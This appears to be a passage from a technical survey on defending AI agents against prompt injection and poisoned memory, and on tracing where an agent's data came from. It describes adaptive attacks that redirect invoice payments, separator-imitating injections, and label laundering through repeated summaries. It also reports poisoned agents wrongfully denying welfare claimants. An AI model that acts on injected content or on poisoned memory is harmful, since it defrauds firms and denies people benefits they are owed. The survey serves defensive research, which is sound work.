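| Plain agent with label checks | 0 | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| Fides, label checks off | 21 | 63.5 | 50.0 | 65.0 | 63.8 |
| Fides, label checks on | 0 | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

AgentDojo's own code counted three successful attacks against Fides with checks on. Costa and colleagues then inspected the runs and discounted three kinds of success for all the agents: calls that the software had blocked, actions that the policy allowed, and attacks that changed only the wording of a reply. The reported zeros therefore mean that no attack broke the policy. For payments, this was the looser policy, which would have allowed the accounts fraud.

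Averaged over the four environments, the plain agent completed 84% of tasks and Fides completed 50%. About 24 points of that loss appeared before any policy check was switched on, much of it because GPT-4o mishandled the variables that Fides uses to hide text, for instance by confusing their names. The policy checks lowered completion by about 11 points. A better model can recover the loss that appeared before the checks. In the travel environment, the reasoning model o1 completed 68% of tasks, compared with 41% for GPT-4o. But a better model can't recover all of the loss from the checks, because some tasks require the agent to follow instructions in an untrusted file.

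### CaMeL on newer models

Garby and colleagues reran CaMeL on the 16 banking tasks, three times each, with each of two 2026-era models, GPT-5.2 and the open model MiMo-v2.5. Switching on CaMeL's policies cut completed runs by nearly half, from 32 of 48 to 18 with GPT-5.2 and from 34 to 18 with MiMo-v2.5. Attacks succeeded in 1 of 240 runs and 4 of 382, respectively, with the policies off, and in none with them on.

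CaMeL's fixed program already resists the standard attack, which inserts instructions. Its policies are meant to stop attacks that supply false data. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) tests such an attack, using text that imitates the separators between data fields so that CaMeL's quarantined model extracts a wrong value. The attack succeeded 49.1% of the time without a defence, 25.0% against CaMeL without policies, and 23.1% against CaMeL with its normal policies. Only the strict setting, which also tracks implicit flows, reduced the rate to zero. According to the paper, complete policies are much harder to write for real deployments.

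Garby and colleagues' agent completed 36 of 48 runs with GPT-5.2 while enforcing its labels, and 2 of 432 attacks succeeded. Endorsement accounts for part of the difference from CaMeL. Without it, completed runs fell from 36 to 30 with one model and from 31 to 26 with another. All these results come from 16 tasks, and the percentages have margins of error of 19 to 27 points either way, so the smaller differences between systems could be due to chance.

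### Filters and tool restriction against an attacker who adapts

AgentDojo's standard attack never changes, so a filter can pass the test by recognising its wording. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead has a language model write an injection and then try again, for six rounds. The model is told only how many times the injection succeeded, not which defence it faces. The paper tests this attacker against ten defences and five models on 57 AgentDojo tasks, which make 389 pairs. The table shows percentages for two of the models.

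| Defence | GPT-4o-mini: tasks completed | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack | GPT-5.4-mini: tasks completed | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.7 | 58.6 | 52.4 | 77.2 | 6.9 | 8.7 |
| Reminder | 68.4 | 39.3 | 40.4 | 80.7 | 0.8 | 2.1 |
| PIGuard | 43.9 | 0.0 | 28.0 | 47.4 | 0.0 | 5.1 |
| DataFilter | 64.9 | 12.6 | 33.4 | 71.9 | 0.8 | 4.6 |
| Progent | 63.2 | 8.2 | 7.7 | 73.7 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
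| ROPE | 59.6 | 6.4 | 4.4 | 66.7 | 0.5 | 1.8 |
| CaMeL | 26.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 52.6 | 1.8 | 1.8 |

The reminder is a sentence placed before each tool result that tells the agent not to follow instructions in that result. PIGuard is a classifier that deletes suspicious sentences, and DataFilter is a language model that rewrites tool results to remove the injection. Progent restricts tool calls to those that a helper model classifies as necessary for the user's request. ROPE traces the origin of each sensitive argument in a tool call and blocks the call if the value came from untrusted content. Of these defenses, ROPE is the closest to label tracking alone.

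One run shows why the filters failed. The user asks the agent to pay a bill. The fixed attack inserts a block of instructions into the bill, and PIGuard deletes the block. The adaptive attack uses an ordinary-looking bill which states that the payment destination has changed and gives the attacker's account number. Nothing in the bill is phrased as an instruction, so PIGuard lets it through and the agent pays. This is the same accounts fraud described earlier, but an automated attacker found it by trial and error.

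Filters also did worst on vague requests. On GPT-4o-mini with PIGuard, the adaptive attack succeeded in 17.3% of cases where the user specified everything, 31.1% where the agent had to look up a detail such as the payee, and 54.2% where the user left the choice of action to the document. The last figure comes from only 24 pairs, but people do give agents such open-ended requests.

The 2024 scores for classifiers are therefore less reliable now. Debenedetti and colleagues reported that a ProtectAI classifier cut attack success to 8%. When Ma and colleagues tested a classifier from the same company with a weaker model, it let through 7.2% of fixed attacks and 15.4% of adaptive ones.

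Tool restriction has performed better. In the simple version from 2024, the model chooses its tools before it reads any untrusted data. This cut attack success on GPT-4o to 7.5% without reducing the number of completed tasks. In Zhong and colleagues' banking runs, it also used about 45% fewer tokens than the undefended agent. Its structural weakness is that it cannot help when the user's task, such as paying a supplier, already needs the tools that the attacker wants. This was true of 17% of the pairs of user and attacker tasks.

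Restricting tools also depends on knowing in advance which tools a task will need. When Ma and colleagues repeated their tests on AgentDyn, a benchmark of more open-ended tasks, Progent cut the share of tasks GPT-4o-mini completed from 46.7% to 6.7%, while ROPE cut it only to 43.3%. The adaptive attack succeeded in 12.7% of cases against Progent and 2.9% against ROPE. This is the best evidence so far that tracking the origin of data can outperform restricting tools, although the ROPE and AgentDyn papers share four authors. CaMeL, which needs hand-written policies for each environment, completed no tasks on AgentDyn, according to the benchmark's developers.

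### Trained resistance

More capable models are no longer easier to attack as a rule. Debenedetti and colleagues found in 2024 that they were, since weaker models often failed at the attacker's task. In Ma and colleagues' tests with no added defence, 0.3% of fixed attacks and 1.8% of adaptive ones succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5. DeepSeek-v4-Flash completed more user tasks (89.5%, against 70.2%), but 22.6% of fixed attacks and 16.5% of adaptive ones succeeded against it. The difference in attack success may well reflect how the developers trained the models, but no one tested the same model with and without such training, so these figures don't measure the effect of training.

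The benchmark tests also can't show how long the resistance will last. Ma and colleagues' attacker has a small budget and almost no information. They cite Nasr and others (2026), who used large resources and full knowledge of each defence to attack defences based on prompting, training and filtering, and raised the attack success rate back above 90% for many of them. Nasr and others did not test any control that restricts the agent's actions.

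A resistant model also makes it hard to test other controls, because there are few attacks left to block. CaMeL cut the success rate of adaptive attacks on Haiku 4.5 from 1.8% to 0.5%, a difference of about five cases, and reduced completed tasks from 70.2% to 40.4%. *Bounded Agents* (2026) describes a test that avoids this problem by inserting the attacker's tool call directly into the run, as if the attacker had completely taken over the model, and checking whether the control stops it. This test is better for operators who expect attacks to improve, because it does not depend on the wording of today's injections.

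### Asking the user

AgentDojo has no users who could approve a tool call, so Zhong and colleagues wrote 37 cases on shopping, payments and flight bookings. In each case, private data such as a card number is already in the conversation, and the control should request approval only when a tool call would disclose that data.

Asking the user to confirm every call, as OpenAI did for its custom GPTs, led to an unnecessary request in 11 of the 37 cases. RTBAS made unnecessary requests in 3 cases with the judge and 6 with the attention screener. Each version also omitted a necessary request in 4 cases because it had blanked out data that the task needed.

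| Control | Completed if the user refuses every request | Completed if the user approves every request |
|---|---|---|
| Ask about every call | 0% | 83% or 91% (the paper gives both) |
| RTBAS, model as judge | 40% | 83% |
| RTBAS, attention screener | 43% | 75% |

RTBAS completed about two-fifths of the tasks without asking the user for approval. This is the only direct comparison here between label tracking and blanket approval, and it had no human participants. The researchers decided which calls warranted a question, and the table assumes a user who always gives the same answer. The results therefore don't account for users who tire of repeated requests and approve them without reading, although this fatigue is the main argument for asking less often.

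Human approval also changes how to interpret the failed tasks in the earlier tests. When AgentDojo's user asks the agent to pay a bill, the payee's account number is in the file, so a control that refuses to pay unverified accounts fails the task. An accounts department would consider that refusal correct and refer the bill to a person. Some of the tasks that Fides and CaMeL failed are effectively referrals, and others are failures by the model, but the scores do not separate them.

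### What the scores can say about priority

An operator needs to set a limit on acceptable attack success first, then compare lost usefulness only among the controls that meet it. Dividing the security gained by the usefulness lost can rank a weak control highly if it barely reduces usefulness. For GPT-4o-mini under adaptive attack, Progent cut attack success by about 13 points for each point of task completion lost, ROPE by about 7, and CaMeL by 1.3. DataFilter had a ratio of nearly 11, yet a third of attacks still succeeded. The reminder had the best ratio because it did not reduce task completion, but 40% of attacks still succeeded.

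The model matters as much as the control. On GPT-5.4-mini, 2.1% of adaptive attacks succeeded with the reminder and 1.8% with CaMeL, a difference of one case in 389, which is too small to show that either control is more secure on that model. CaMeL reduced task completion by 25 percentage points, and the reminder did not reduce it. A stronger attacker would probably get past the reminder, which is only a sentence of text, so these results don't establish that it is as good as information-flow control.

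The ratio also leaves out how often attacks happen. Every pair in the test contains an attack, but most real invoices do not. If one task in a thousand contained an injection, then on the GPT-4o-mini figures Progent would prevent about 0.45 successful attacks per thousand tasks and leave 35 more tasks unfinished, and CaMeL would prevent 0.52 and leave 404 unfinished. Whether either control is worth using depends on the cost of one fraudulent payment compared with the cost of returning a task to a clerk. AgentDojo counts every attacker's goal equally, whatever the damage.

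Each row in these tables adds one measure to an agent with no other protection. The comparisons therefore don't measure how much label tracking would add at a firm that already restricts tools and requires approval for new payees, which is a more serious gap for such a firm.

The benchmark's design also limits its results. The attacker can write only in marked places, which makes it easy to label the right data as untrusted, and the agent has a fixed set of tools whose descriptions nobody has tampered with. Rankings may change when the attacker gets in somewhere else. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) compares 13 models on two attack surfaces to test whether conclusions from one carry over to the other. The benchmark also checks only the outcome of a run, so an agent can score perfectly without any record of why it acted. Wang and colleagues found no benchmark in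 their catalogue that tests the whole chain of provenance.

The largest omission is attacks that span more than one task. Each AgentDojo run consists of one task with a fresh history, so the email of 2 March and the payment of 16 March would be two separate runs, with nothing carried from one to the other. Debenedetti and colleagues noted that an injection could tell the agent to wait until a later task supplied the right tools, and that their benchmark did not cover this.

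## Experiments on tracing data across sessions and through memory

In 2026 several groups published tests in which an agent's memory carries over from one session to the next. An auditor that saves labels can usually trace a stored note to its source, but removing the note and everything derived from it is harder. Most results come from scripted cases written by the people who built the control.

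### How NeuroTaint reconstructs a path

NeuroTaint, a system built by Cai and colleagues, records an agent's run and reports afterwards which untrusted source influenced which action, but it does not block anything. The operator lists which tools count as sources, such as the mail reader, and which count as sinks, such as the payment tool.

1. When the agent reads the email, NeuroTaint labels the text with its source and a confidence score, and adds the call to a provenance graph. Each node in the graph is a tool call, with its arguments, labels and session. Each edge records which label passed between two calls and how strong the evidence for that is.
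2. When the agent saves the note, NeuroTaint stores the labels in a metadata field next to it. At the end of the session it writes the whole graph to disk.
3. On 16 March it reloads the graph, and when the memory search returns the note, it restores the note's labels. It raises no alarm yet, because an agent may retrieve a note and never use it.
4. When the agent calls the payment tool, NeuroTaint checks whether any content from the email appears in the call.
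5. If it finds none, it checks whether the email changed the decision to make the call.

The content check runs up to four comparisons, starting with the one that takes the least compute. NeuroTaint adds a unique random string to what the source tool returns and looks for that string at the sink. It then finds the longest sequence that occurs in the same order in both texts, divides its length by that of the shorter text, and raises an alarm if the result reaches 0.15. Next it compares the meaning of the two texts using numerical representations, with a threshold of 0.60, or 0.85 for text retrieved from memory. Finally it splits a long source into chunks so that it doesn't miss one planted paragraph in a long web page. The fraudster's account number would reach the payment tool unchanged, and the second comparison would find it.

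The control check looks for implicit flows, such as paying early because an email mentioned a late-payment penalty. NeuroTaint copies the agent's history, replaces the email with neutral text, and asks a language model whether the agent would still have made the same call. This takes less computation than replaying the task, but the result is only one model's prediction of what another would do, with a confidence score that the predicting model also estimates. NeuroTaint also removes only one source at a time. If two emails mention the penalty, the agent would still pay early with either one removed, so the check could miss the influence of both.

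The audit takes an average of 0.25 seconds per run and happens after the agent has finished, so users don't wait for it.

### TaintBench

Cai and colleagues found no existing benchmark that labels flows from source to sink, so they wrote TaintBench, which has 400 scenarios, 20 for each of 20 agent frameworks (software kits for building agents). In half of the scenarios, untrusted text reaches a sink or changes what the agent does there. In the other half, the source and the sink both appear in the run, but the source does not influence the sink. Each scenario ran five times with GPT-4.1 mini and counted as flagged if a detector flagged at least three of the runs.

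NeuroTaint flagged 187 of the 200 real flows and 16 of the 200 other scenarios. Its precision, the share of alarms that are correct, is 187/203 = 0.921. Its recall, the share of real flows that it finds, is 187/200 = 0.935. F1 combines the two in a way that penalises a low value of either:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.928

Fides, Microsoft's label-checking planner, flagged 108 real flows and raised 106 false alarms, with a precision of 0.505, a recall of 0.540 and an F1 of 0.522.

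| Type of scenario | Number | Flagged by NeuroTaint | Flagged by Fides |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Real flow** | | | |
| Text copied | 60 | 60 | 45 |
| Fragments of a long text | 15 | 15 | 6 |
| Text reworded over several steps | 42 | 35 | 31 |
| Borderline rewording | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Influence on the decision only | 40 | 37 | 17 |
| Flow across sessions or agents | 30 | 28 | 5 |
| Source trusted or unlabelled | 10 | 10 | 1 |
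| **No flow** | | | |
| Source and sink unrelated | 180 | 1 | 94 |
| Similar topic | 14 | 14 | 9 |
| Content the model already knew | 6 | 1 | 3 |

NeuroTaint was wrong about all 14 scenarios in which the source and the sink merely covered the same topic. The accounts firm would have this problem whenever a clerk types in an account number that also appears in a stored email. The number in the payment would match the email, and comparing texts cannot show whether the agent used the clerk's copy or the email's.

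### What the comparison with Fides measures

Fides has to decide before an action, so it treats any untrusted text the model has read as a possible influence. TaintBench counts this caution as an error, and most of the 106 false alarms come from it. The same caution makes the reports nearly useless to an auditor that reviews a finished run.

The gap on flows across sessions has a simpler cause. In the test, Fides kept no labels after a session ended, so it could not connect the earlier data to the later action. A memory store that keeps labels, like the one in SPA, would provide them. Cai and colleagues did not test Fides with such a store, so the 28 to 5 result shows the value of saving labels but not whether NeuroTaint's text comparisons and model queries add anything beyond that.

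The results for individual frameworks also suggest that much depended on how Fides was connected. It raised no alarms on four frameworks, which accounts for 40 of its 92 misses. On most of the others it flagged eight of the ten harmless scenarios, but on LangGraph it raised no false alarms and reached an F1 of 0.889. Excluding the four frameworks without alarms raises its overall F1 only to 0.578, below the 0.667 that a detector would score by flagging every scenario.

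Two authors reasonably checked all the scenario templates before anyone computed a score. The similarity thresholds are more worrying, because NeuroTaint's "safe-control policies" use 0.95 instead of 0.60. If those policies applied to the harmless scenarios, as the name suggests, the detector required a closer match to raise an alarm in the cases where an alarm would be wrong. An operator could not set thresholds this way, because nobody knows in advance which runs are harmless.

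NeuroTaint and Fides scored almost the same on InjecAgent and ToolEmu, two benchmarks written by other groups. Those benchmarks test whether an action was unsafe, not where its data came from, so they don't settle the matter either. Wang and colleagues list both systems as preprints without peer review in their survey of agent provenance.

NeuroTaint's recall fell to 0.547 when Claude Opus 4.6 ran the agent. This figure can understate the share of actual flows that NeuroTaint detected, because TaintBench fixes the correct answer for each scenario in advance. When a stronger model refuses to act on the planted text, no flow takes place, but the benchmark still records a miss.

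### What false alarms would cost

A precision of 0.921 means that about one alarm in 13 is false, but only where half of all runs contain a real flow, as in TaintBench. The false-positive rate, 16/200 = 8%, is a better starting point for an operator. If a share b of runs contains a real flow, then

precision = 0.935b / (0.935b + 0.08(1 − b))

Suppose the accounts agent completes 10,000 tasks a month.

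| Share of tasks with a real flow | Real flows flagged | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,675 | 400 | 92.1% |
| 10% | 935 | 720 | 56.5% |
| 1% | 94 | 792 | 10.6% |
| 0.1% | 9 | 799 | 1.2% |

At a base rate of 1%, staff would review 886 alarms a month to find 94 real flows. At five minutes per alarm, this would take about 74 hours, and people who see eight or nine false alarms for every real one tend to stop reading them carefully.

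The 8% false-alarm rate is uncertain, because 15 of the 16 false alarms came from the 20 hardest harmless scenarios. On the other 180, the rate was 0.6%. At that rate and a base rate of 1%, there would be about 55 false alarms a month and precision would be 63%. An accounts department is probably closer to the hard cases, since its emails, invoices and clerks' requests all mention the same suppliers and amounts.

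A real flow also isn't necessarily fraudulent. Nearly every invoice payment uses data from the supplier, so if the operator counts all supplier text as untrusted, the base rate could be close to 100%. Most alarms would then be correct but wouldn't help detect fraud. The firm needs a narrower rule, such as one that flags a payment only if its account number came from an unendorsed email.

Cai and colleagues also had a second language model, Claude Opus 4.6, review the 203 flagged scenarios and decide which actions to block. It dismissed all 16 false alarms, but also 8 of the 187 real flows. Eliminating the false alarms seems worth missing those 8 flows. However, even with zero false alarms in 200 scenarios, the true rate could be as high as about 1.5%, or 150 a month at the accounts firm.

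### One false note in a benefits agent

An auditor is useful only if someone has a reason to investigate, and a false memory may not give them one. In *The Containment Gap*, Hossain, Hossain and colleagues (2026) built a simulated agent with LangChain, a widely used framework, to decide welfare claims. They told it to approve a claim if income was below $40,000 and the household had more than two members. The invented applicants came from five regions.

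Each run covered 40 claims. At claim 11, the researchers wrote a false policy note into the agent's memory to deny applicants from Region B with incomes under $30,000. In all three runs with Qwen-2.5 3B, a small open model, the agent wrongly denied every eligible applicant the note targeted from then on. Average accuracy fell from 90.8% to 55.8%. The published curve shows a gradual decline after claim 11 because it averages over 20 claims at a time, but the effect on targeted applicants was immediate.

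The better models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o, also denied every applicant the note targeted, although their overall accuracy fell only from 100% to 87.5%, or five wrong decisions in 40. The small model made more mistakes about people the note did not mention, which would make the attack on it easier to notice.

Hossain and colleagues tested a more realistic rule, which made the harm harder to see. It had five conditions instead of two, including a dependent child and two years' residency, and each run used 80 claims.

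| | Claude Sonnet 4.6, clean | Claude Sonnet 4.6, poisoned | GPT-4o-mini, clean | GPT-4o-mini, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 100% | 92.5% | 92.5% | 90% |
| Wrongful denials in Region B | 0% | 75% | 25% | 87.5% |

These rates are consistent with a group of only eight eligible applicants in Region B. With GPT-4o-mini, wrongful denials in that group would have risen from two to seven. Errors across all 80 claims rose only from six to eight, because the model happened to make fewer mistakes elsewhere. An official who watched overall accuracy would have seen a 2.5-point drop and probably attributed it to chance. A real benefits office would find the change even harder to detect, since it doesn't have the correct answer to each claim at hand.

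A table of denials by region would have revealed the corruption in *The Containment Gap* without any tracking of data, so the version of its abstract listed by ICML, a machine-learning conference, slightly overstates the problem when it calls the corruption "invisible to standard monitoring". But someone would have to think of breaking denials down by region, and an attacker can choose a group that nobody tabulates. If each decision recorded the notes it relied on, staff could find one recent note behind an unusual number of denials and list everyone affected.

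The groups are small. The agent's memory was also a running transcript of the conversation, so the false note was in the model's context for every later claim. An agent that searches a large store for relevant notes might have retrieved the false note less often.

### The validator and the policy gate

Hossain and colleagues tested two controls, neither of which uses a language model. One is a memory validator that checks each write before the agent stores it. It rejects text from outside sources if the text matches a list of phrases for overriding policy or is not in a fixed data format. It also rejects text from any source that matches a pattern for denying people by group. With the validator on, the false note never reached memory, and none of the targeted decisions changed under the simple rule. Under the five-part rule, one of about six still changed with GPT-4o-mini. The check took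 0.016 milliseconds per write.

The policy gate checks tool calls against a list of permitted tools and file locations. In a separate test, it stopped all 100 attacks, in which prompts told the agent to read forbidden files, contact unauthorised services or overwrite protected records. The gate was not what stopped the false note, and it could hardly have done so, because the agent is allowed to deny claims. The agent is also allowed to pay suppliers.

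The validator checked for notes very similar to the one in the test, and Hossain and colleagues concede that an attacker could reword a note to get past it. The accounts email would not need rewording, because the agent writes "new bank details" itself, so the validator would treat the text as the agent's own and check it only for denials by group. The validator also discards rejected writes without alerting anyone. Moving them to a quarantine area would take little effort and let an investigator examine them.

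### Keeping the origin when the agent rewrites a note

*Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) measures how often an agent's summary hides that its content came from an outside source. Attacks that relied on such summaries succeeded up to 93.3% of the time with one open model. On AgentDojo tasks, where direct injection often failed, at least 95.8% of the stored summaries still made the outsider's text look like part of the user's history. Defences that examined the wording either missed the attacks or also blocked legitimate actions. Checking the recorded origin allowed no unauthorised actions with any model tested.

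*MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) describes how a memory can keep such a record. Every entry carries a digital signature from whoever wrote it, and a tamper-evident log holds a fingerprint of each entry. The system also links each new entry to the older entries the model retrieved when writing it, and weights each link by how much the older entry contributed. If a chain of links, each weighted above a set threshold, leads back to an outside source, the system treats the entry as untrusted. The agent may still read the entry, but may not use it to justify a sensitive action such as a payment.

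The experiments tested three kinds of attack: entries planted directly in memory, false records of past experience, and outside text that the agent had summarised. Signatures alone stopped only the first, because the agent's own summaries have valid signatures. The full system stopped all three. The tests used fixed scripts with pre-set link weights, so the results confirm that the rules work as designed but don't estimate how often they would work in practice.

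The trials with live models are more informative, though small. In one session the agent summarised a vendor's document into memory, and in the next it retrieved the summary, which could lead it to send an email. Without a defence, GPT-5.3-Codex sent the email in 5 of 20 trials. With MemLineage it never did, but the 95% intervals overlap (0% to 16% with MemLineage, 11% to 47% without a defence). GPT-5.2 never tried to send the email, with or without a defence, and Ouyang and Hou rightly don't count this as a success for their system. *MemSecBench* (2026), a benchmark for poisoned memory, similarly doesn't count a case as a successful defence if the false entry never reaches the store.

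The weights are the weak point, because an attacker who can get a note summarised often enough may remove its untrusted label. In one of the tests, the first link has a weight of 0.9 and each further rewrite multiplies the weight by 0.7. The fifth link therefore has a weight of 0.9 × 0.7⁴ ≈ 0.22, and with a threshold of 0.3 the entry would no longer count as untrusted. A lower threshold prevents this but marks more of the agent's memory as untrusted.

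*When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) also finds that protection depends on the whole chain. The memory system it tests gives less weight to claims from less trusted channels, which stopped a false claim from the web. When the same claim came through a tool that the agent trusted, the attack succeeded every time. The attack's success rate returned to zero only when the claim kept the low rating of its original source. The paper leaves a practical way of preserving that rating to future work. The system also rejected a correct update because it came from a source with a low rating.

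How the agent uses the provenance record also matters. In *Utility Under Attack* (2026), plainly worded false statements made up 1.2% of a memory and destroyed two-thirds of its value to the agent. Ranking search results partly by provenance worked no better than having no defence. Lowering a false note in the rankings does not help if the agent still retrieves it, whereas the rules that worked in the other experiments stopped an action at the sink whatever the ranking. *Utility Under Attack* proposes, but does not test, a fixed limit on how much of the retrieved text may come from untrusted sources.

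### Removing a false note and its effects

Blocking the payment leaves the false note in memory, where the agent will find it again next month. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) therefore requires separate evidence for claims of repair. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested a repair method on 150 scripted tasks in shopping, travel and customer support. In each task, a false, outdated or misattributed memory had already led the agent to a wrong answer, and the repair method started with the faulty memory already identified.

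The method builds a graph from the agent's records and follows it forward from the bad memory to every claim, plan, tool call and later note that depended on it. It keeps anything supported by an unaffected source, deletes the bad memory, and quarantines unsupported notes that repeat its specific facts. The agent then redoes only the steps needed for the corrected answer.

This gave a correct answer in 85.3% of cases, the highest rate among the methods compared. But when the researchers loaded the repaired memory into a new session and asked again, 26.6% of the repaired cases failed. The repair therefore lasted in about 63% of all cases, and the methods rank differently by this measure.

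| Repair method | Correct after repair | Failed when asked again | Repair lasted | Model calls per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erase the whole memory | 40.7% | 19.7% | 33% | 4.0 |
| Delete the memories the agent had retrieved | 34.0% | 43.1% | 19% | 4.1 |
| A model reviews the run and decides what to redo | 77.3% | 12.1% | 68% | 9.8 |
| Follow dependencies, redo only needed steps | 85.3% | 26.6% | 63% | 5.7 |
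| Follow dependencies, redo nearly everything | 84.0% | 7.1% | 78% | 24.0 |

Erasing everything worked poorly because the agent needed its other memories to answer correctly. Redoing nearly all the steps was the most reliable method. It took 24 model calls, four times as many as the selective version, but that is a trivial expense for a firm that has just sent money to a fraudster.

The 150 cases barely tested quarantine. They contained 143 notes that might have derived from a bad memory, and the method found enough support to keep 141 and quarantined none. Its standard of support is lenient, since a note needs only one unaffected source, which may back only part of its claim. The method would probably also keep the accounts firm's second note, "paid supplier at new account, successful", because it quarantines a note only if the note repeats a number, date or similar detail from the bad one,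 and this note contains no account number.

Wang, Yu and colleagues ran each configuration once. Their method needs complete records of what the agent read and wrote, and a memory product that can delete a single entry. Munirathinam (2026), who proposes a common format for agent memory called *memorywire*, reports that the memory product Cognee does not give other software the identifiers of the entries that software adds, so the software cannot later delete an individual entry. Repairing the agent's memory also does not recover the payment, so the firm has to call its bank.

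## Deployed systems: how provenance is recorded and kept

Repairing an agent's memory or investigating a fraud depends on records kept before anything went wrong. Commercial agent platforms usually record enough to reconstruct the order of events within a task, but rarely which email or note a value came from. Some also omit the text of prompts and tool results unless the operator asks for it.

### What a standard trace contains

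OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that publishes common formats for recording what software does. Its basic record is the span, which covers one operation, such as a model call or a tool call. All spans from one task share a trace identifier, and each span also includes the identifier of its parent, the span that called it. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* specifies which details of an agent's work to record in a span.

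| Requirement level | Main fields |
|---|---|
| Required | Type of operation; for a model call, also the model's provider |
| Required when available | Conversation identifier, requested model, identifier of the data source searched |
| Recommended | Model that answered, token counts, tool name, identifier of the tool call |
| Only if the operator opts in | Instructions, prompts, replies, tool arguments, tool results, search queries, retrieved documents |

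With these defaults, the accounts firm's trace would record that the payment tool ran on 16 March but not the amount or account number, because both are tool arguments.

OpenTelemetry leaves the text out because it is often sensitive and bulky, and because the engineers who read traces may not be allowed to read customers' messages. For production systems with sensitive data or heavy traffic, it recommends keeping the text in a separate store with its own access controls and putting a reference in the span. The document still lists a common format for these references as a "to do" item, so for now each firm has to devise its own.

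Many operators save money by keeping only a sample of their traces, which creates another gap. If a firm keeps each trace independently with probability p, it keeps both the 2 March and 16 March traces with probability p², or one case in a hundred at a 10% sampling rate. A firm can avoid this by keeping every trace of tasks that write to memory or move money.

The format is also still changing. In June 2026 the project moved the conventions to their own repository. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026), a post on the site of the software vendor TrueFoundry, reports that they had no official release there by 21 August. The new version adds memory operations, so a trace can now identify a memory write. However, in the earlier version, none of the fields for model calls, searches or tool calls indicates how far the operator trusts the data.

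### What three platforms record

Microsoft automatically logs use of its Copilot assistants for customers that have auditing switched on. Each record identifies the user, the time, the agent and its version, and lists the files, emails and other resources that Copilot accessed. For each resource, the record also shows whether a detector found a prompt injection and gives the sensitivity label, which marks confidentiality, but it has no integrity label. The supplier's email contains no instruction, so the detector would probably find nothing. The record would list both the email and the invoice but would not show which one supplied the account number.

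These logs leave out the text of the conversation. For agents built in Copilot Studio, Microsoft logs only an identifier for the transcript. TechInformed's *Microsoft playbook makes AI incident response a telemetry problem* reports that the company's incident guide directs investigators to separate search tools for the text of prompts, responses and memory. A post on Microsoft's community site contradicts both accounts by listing prompt content among the logged fields. An administrator can settle this by opening one of their own organization's log records before an incident occurs.

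OpenAI's Agents SDK, a kit for building agents, has the opposite default. According to OpenAI's *Tracing*, the kit records model calls, tool calls and handoffs between agents unless the developer turns this off. Under a code change proposed by OpenAI (2025), traces include sensitive data unless a developer changes a setting. An investigator would then have the account number, but so would anyone else with access to the traces. Customers whose contracts forbid OpenAI to retain any data can't use the tracing feature, so they have to build their own records.

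Anthropic's hosted service, Managed Agents, keeps the most useful record of memory. *Using agent memory* explains that every change to a stored memory creates an immutable version attributed to the session that made it. This links the note of 2 March to its session, which an ordinary trace does not do. The agent's reads and writes also appear in the session's event stream as tool calls with results. To trace the note back to the email, an investigator would have to go through that stream and judge what the agent had read that led to the note.

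The same page warns that an agent reading untrusted material may be tricked into writing malicious content to memory, which later sessions then read as trusted. By default, an agent can read and write any store attached to its session. But Anthropic allows up to eight stores per session, each of which can be made read-only, and the accounts firm could use this as a crude form of labelling. It could keep verified supplier accounts in a read-only store, let the agent write its notes in another, and have the payment tool accept account numbers only from the read-only store. The payment tool would then ignore any "new bank details" the agent wrote in its notes.

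### The accounts payment as a trace and as provenance

Below are five tool calls from the accounts case as ordinary trace entries. Parent 00 is the agent's run as a whole.

| Trace | Span | Parent | Date | Tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7f3a | 01 | 00 | 2 March | read_email |
| 7f3a | 02 | 00 | 2 March | save_note |
| b920 | 01 | 00 | 16 March | get_invoice |
| b920 | 02 | 00 | 16 March | search_notes |
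| b920 | 03 | 00 | 16 March | send_payment |

Nothing connects the two traces. The parent column doesn't help, because it records which operation called which, and the same run of the agent called all three tools on 16 March. An investigator who opted in to recording arguments and results could search for the account number and find it in both traces. This works for a number that the agent copies exactly, but it would miss a reworded claim, such as a note that the supplier "now prefers early payment".

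A provenance record needs a different kind of parent, namely the earlier records that the data came from.

| Record | Event | Source | Data parents | Integrity label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r1 | Email read | Outside sender, with address | None | Untrusted |
| r2 | Note saved | Accounts agent, session 7f3a | r1 | Untrusted |
| r3 | Invoice amount fetched | Accounts system, approved by clerk | None | Trusted |
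| r4 | Note retrieved | Memory entry written in r2 | r2 | Untrusted |
| r5 | Payment sent | Accounts agent, at the clerk's request | Amount: r3. Account number: r4 | Amount trusted, account number untrusted |

The investigator can now follow the account number from r5 to r4, r2 and r1 without reading any of the text. The investigator can also find the other notes and payments that the email affected by searching for every record with r1 among its ancestors. The last row lists separate parents for the amount and the account number. If it listed only "r3, r4", the investigator would know that the payment drew on an untrusted note, but not whether the note supplied the amount or the account number.

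These fields take up little space, but they are harder to fill in correctly than the fields of a trace. The software can identify the parent of r4 with certainty because it fetched the note itself. It can identify the parent of r2 only if the account number was passed in a variable, as in Fides. If the model read the email along with a dozen others and then wrote the note in its own words, the software can record only that the note may have come from any of them. An accurate record would list all of them and mark the links as possible.

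### W3C PROV and PROV-AGENT

Firms don't need to invent the structure of such records. In 2013 the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets standards for the web, published PROV, a general model of provenance with three kinds of object. An entity is a piece of data, an activity is a process that uses or produces data, and an agent is whoever bears responsibility for an activity, which can be a person, an organisation or a program. In PROV, part of the accounts case looks like this:

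```
save_note      used               email
note           wasGeneratedBy     save_note
send_payment   used               note
send_payment   used               invoice
payment_order  wasGeneratedBy     send_payment
send_payment   wasAssociatedWith  accounts_agent
```

These lines show that the payment used the note and the invoice, but not which of the two supplied the account number. A fraud investigator also needs the links between particular pieces of data, which PROV records with a separate relation, wasDerivedFrom.

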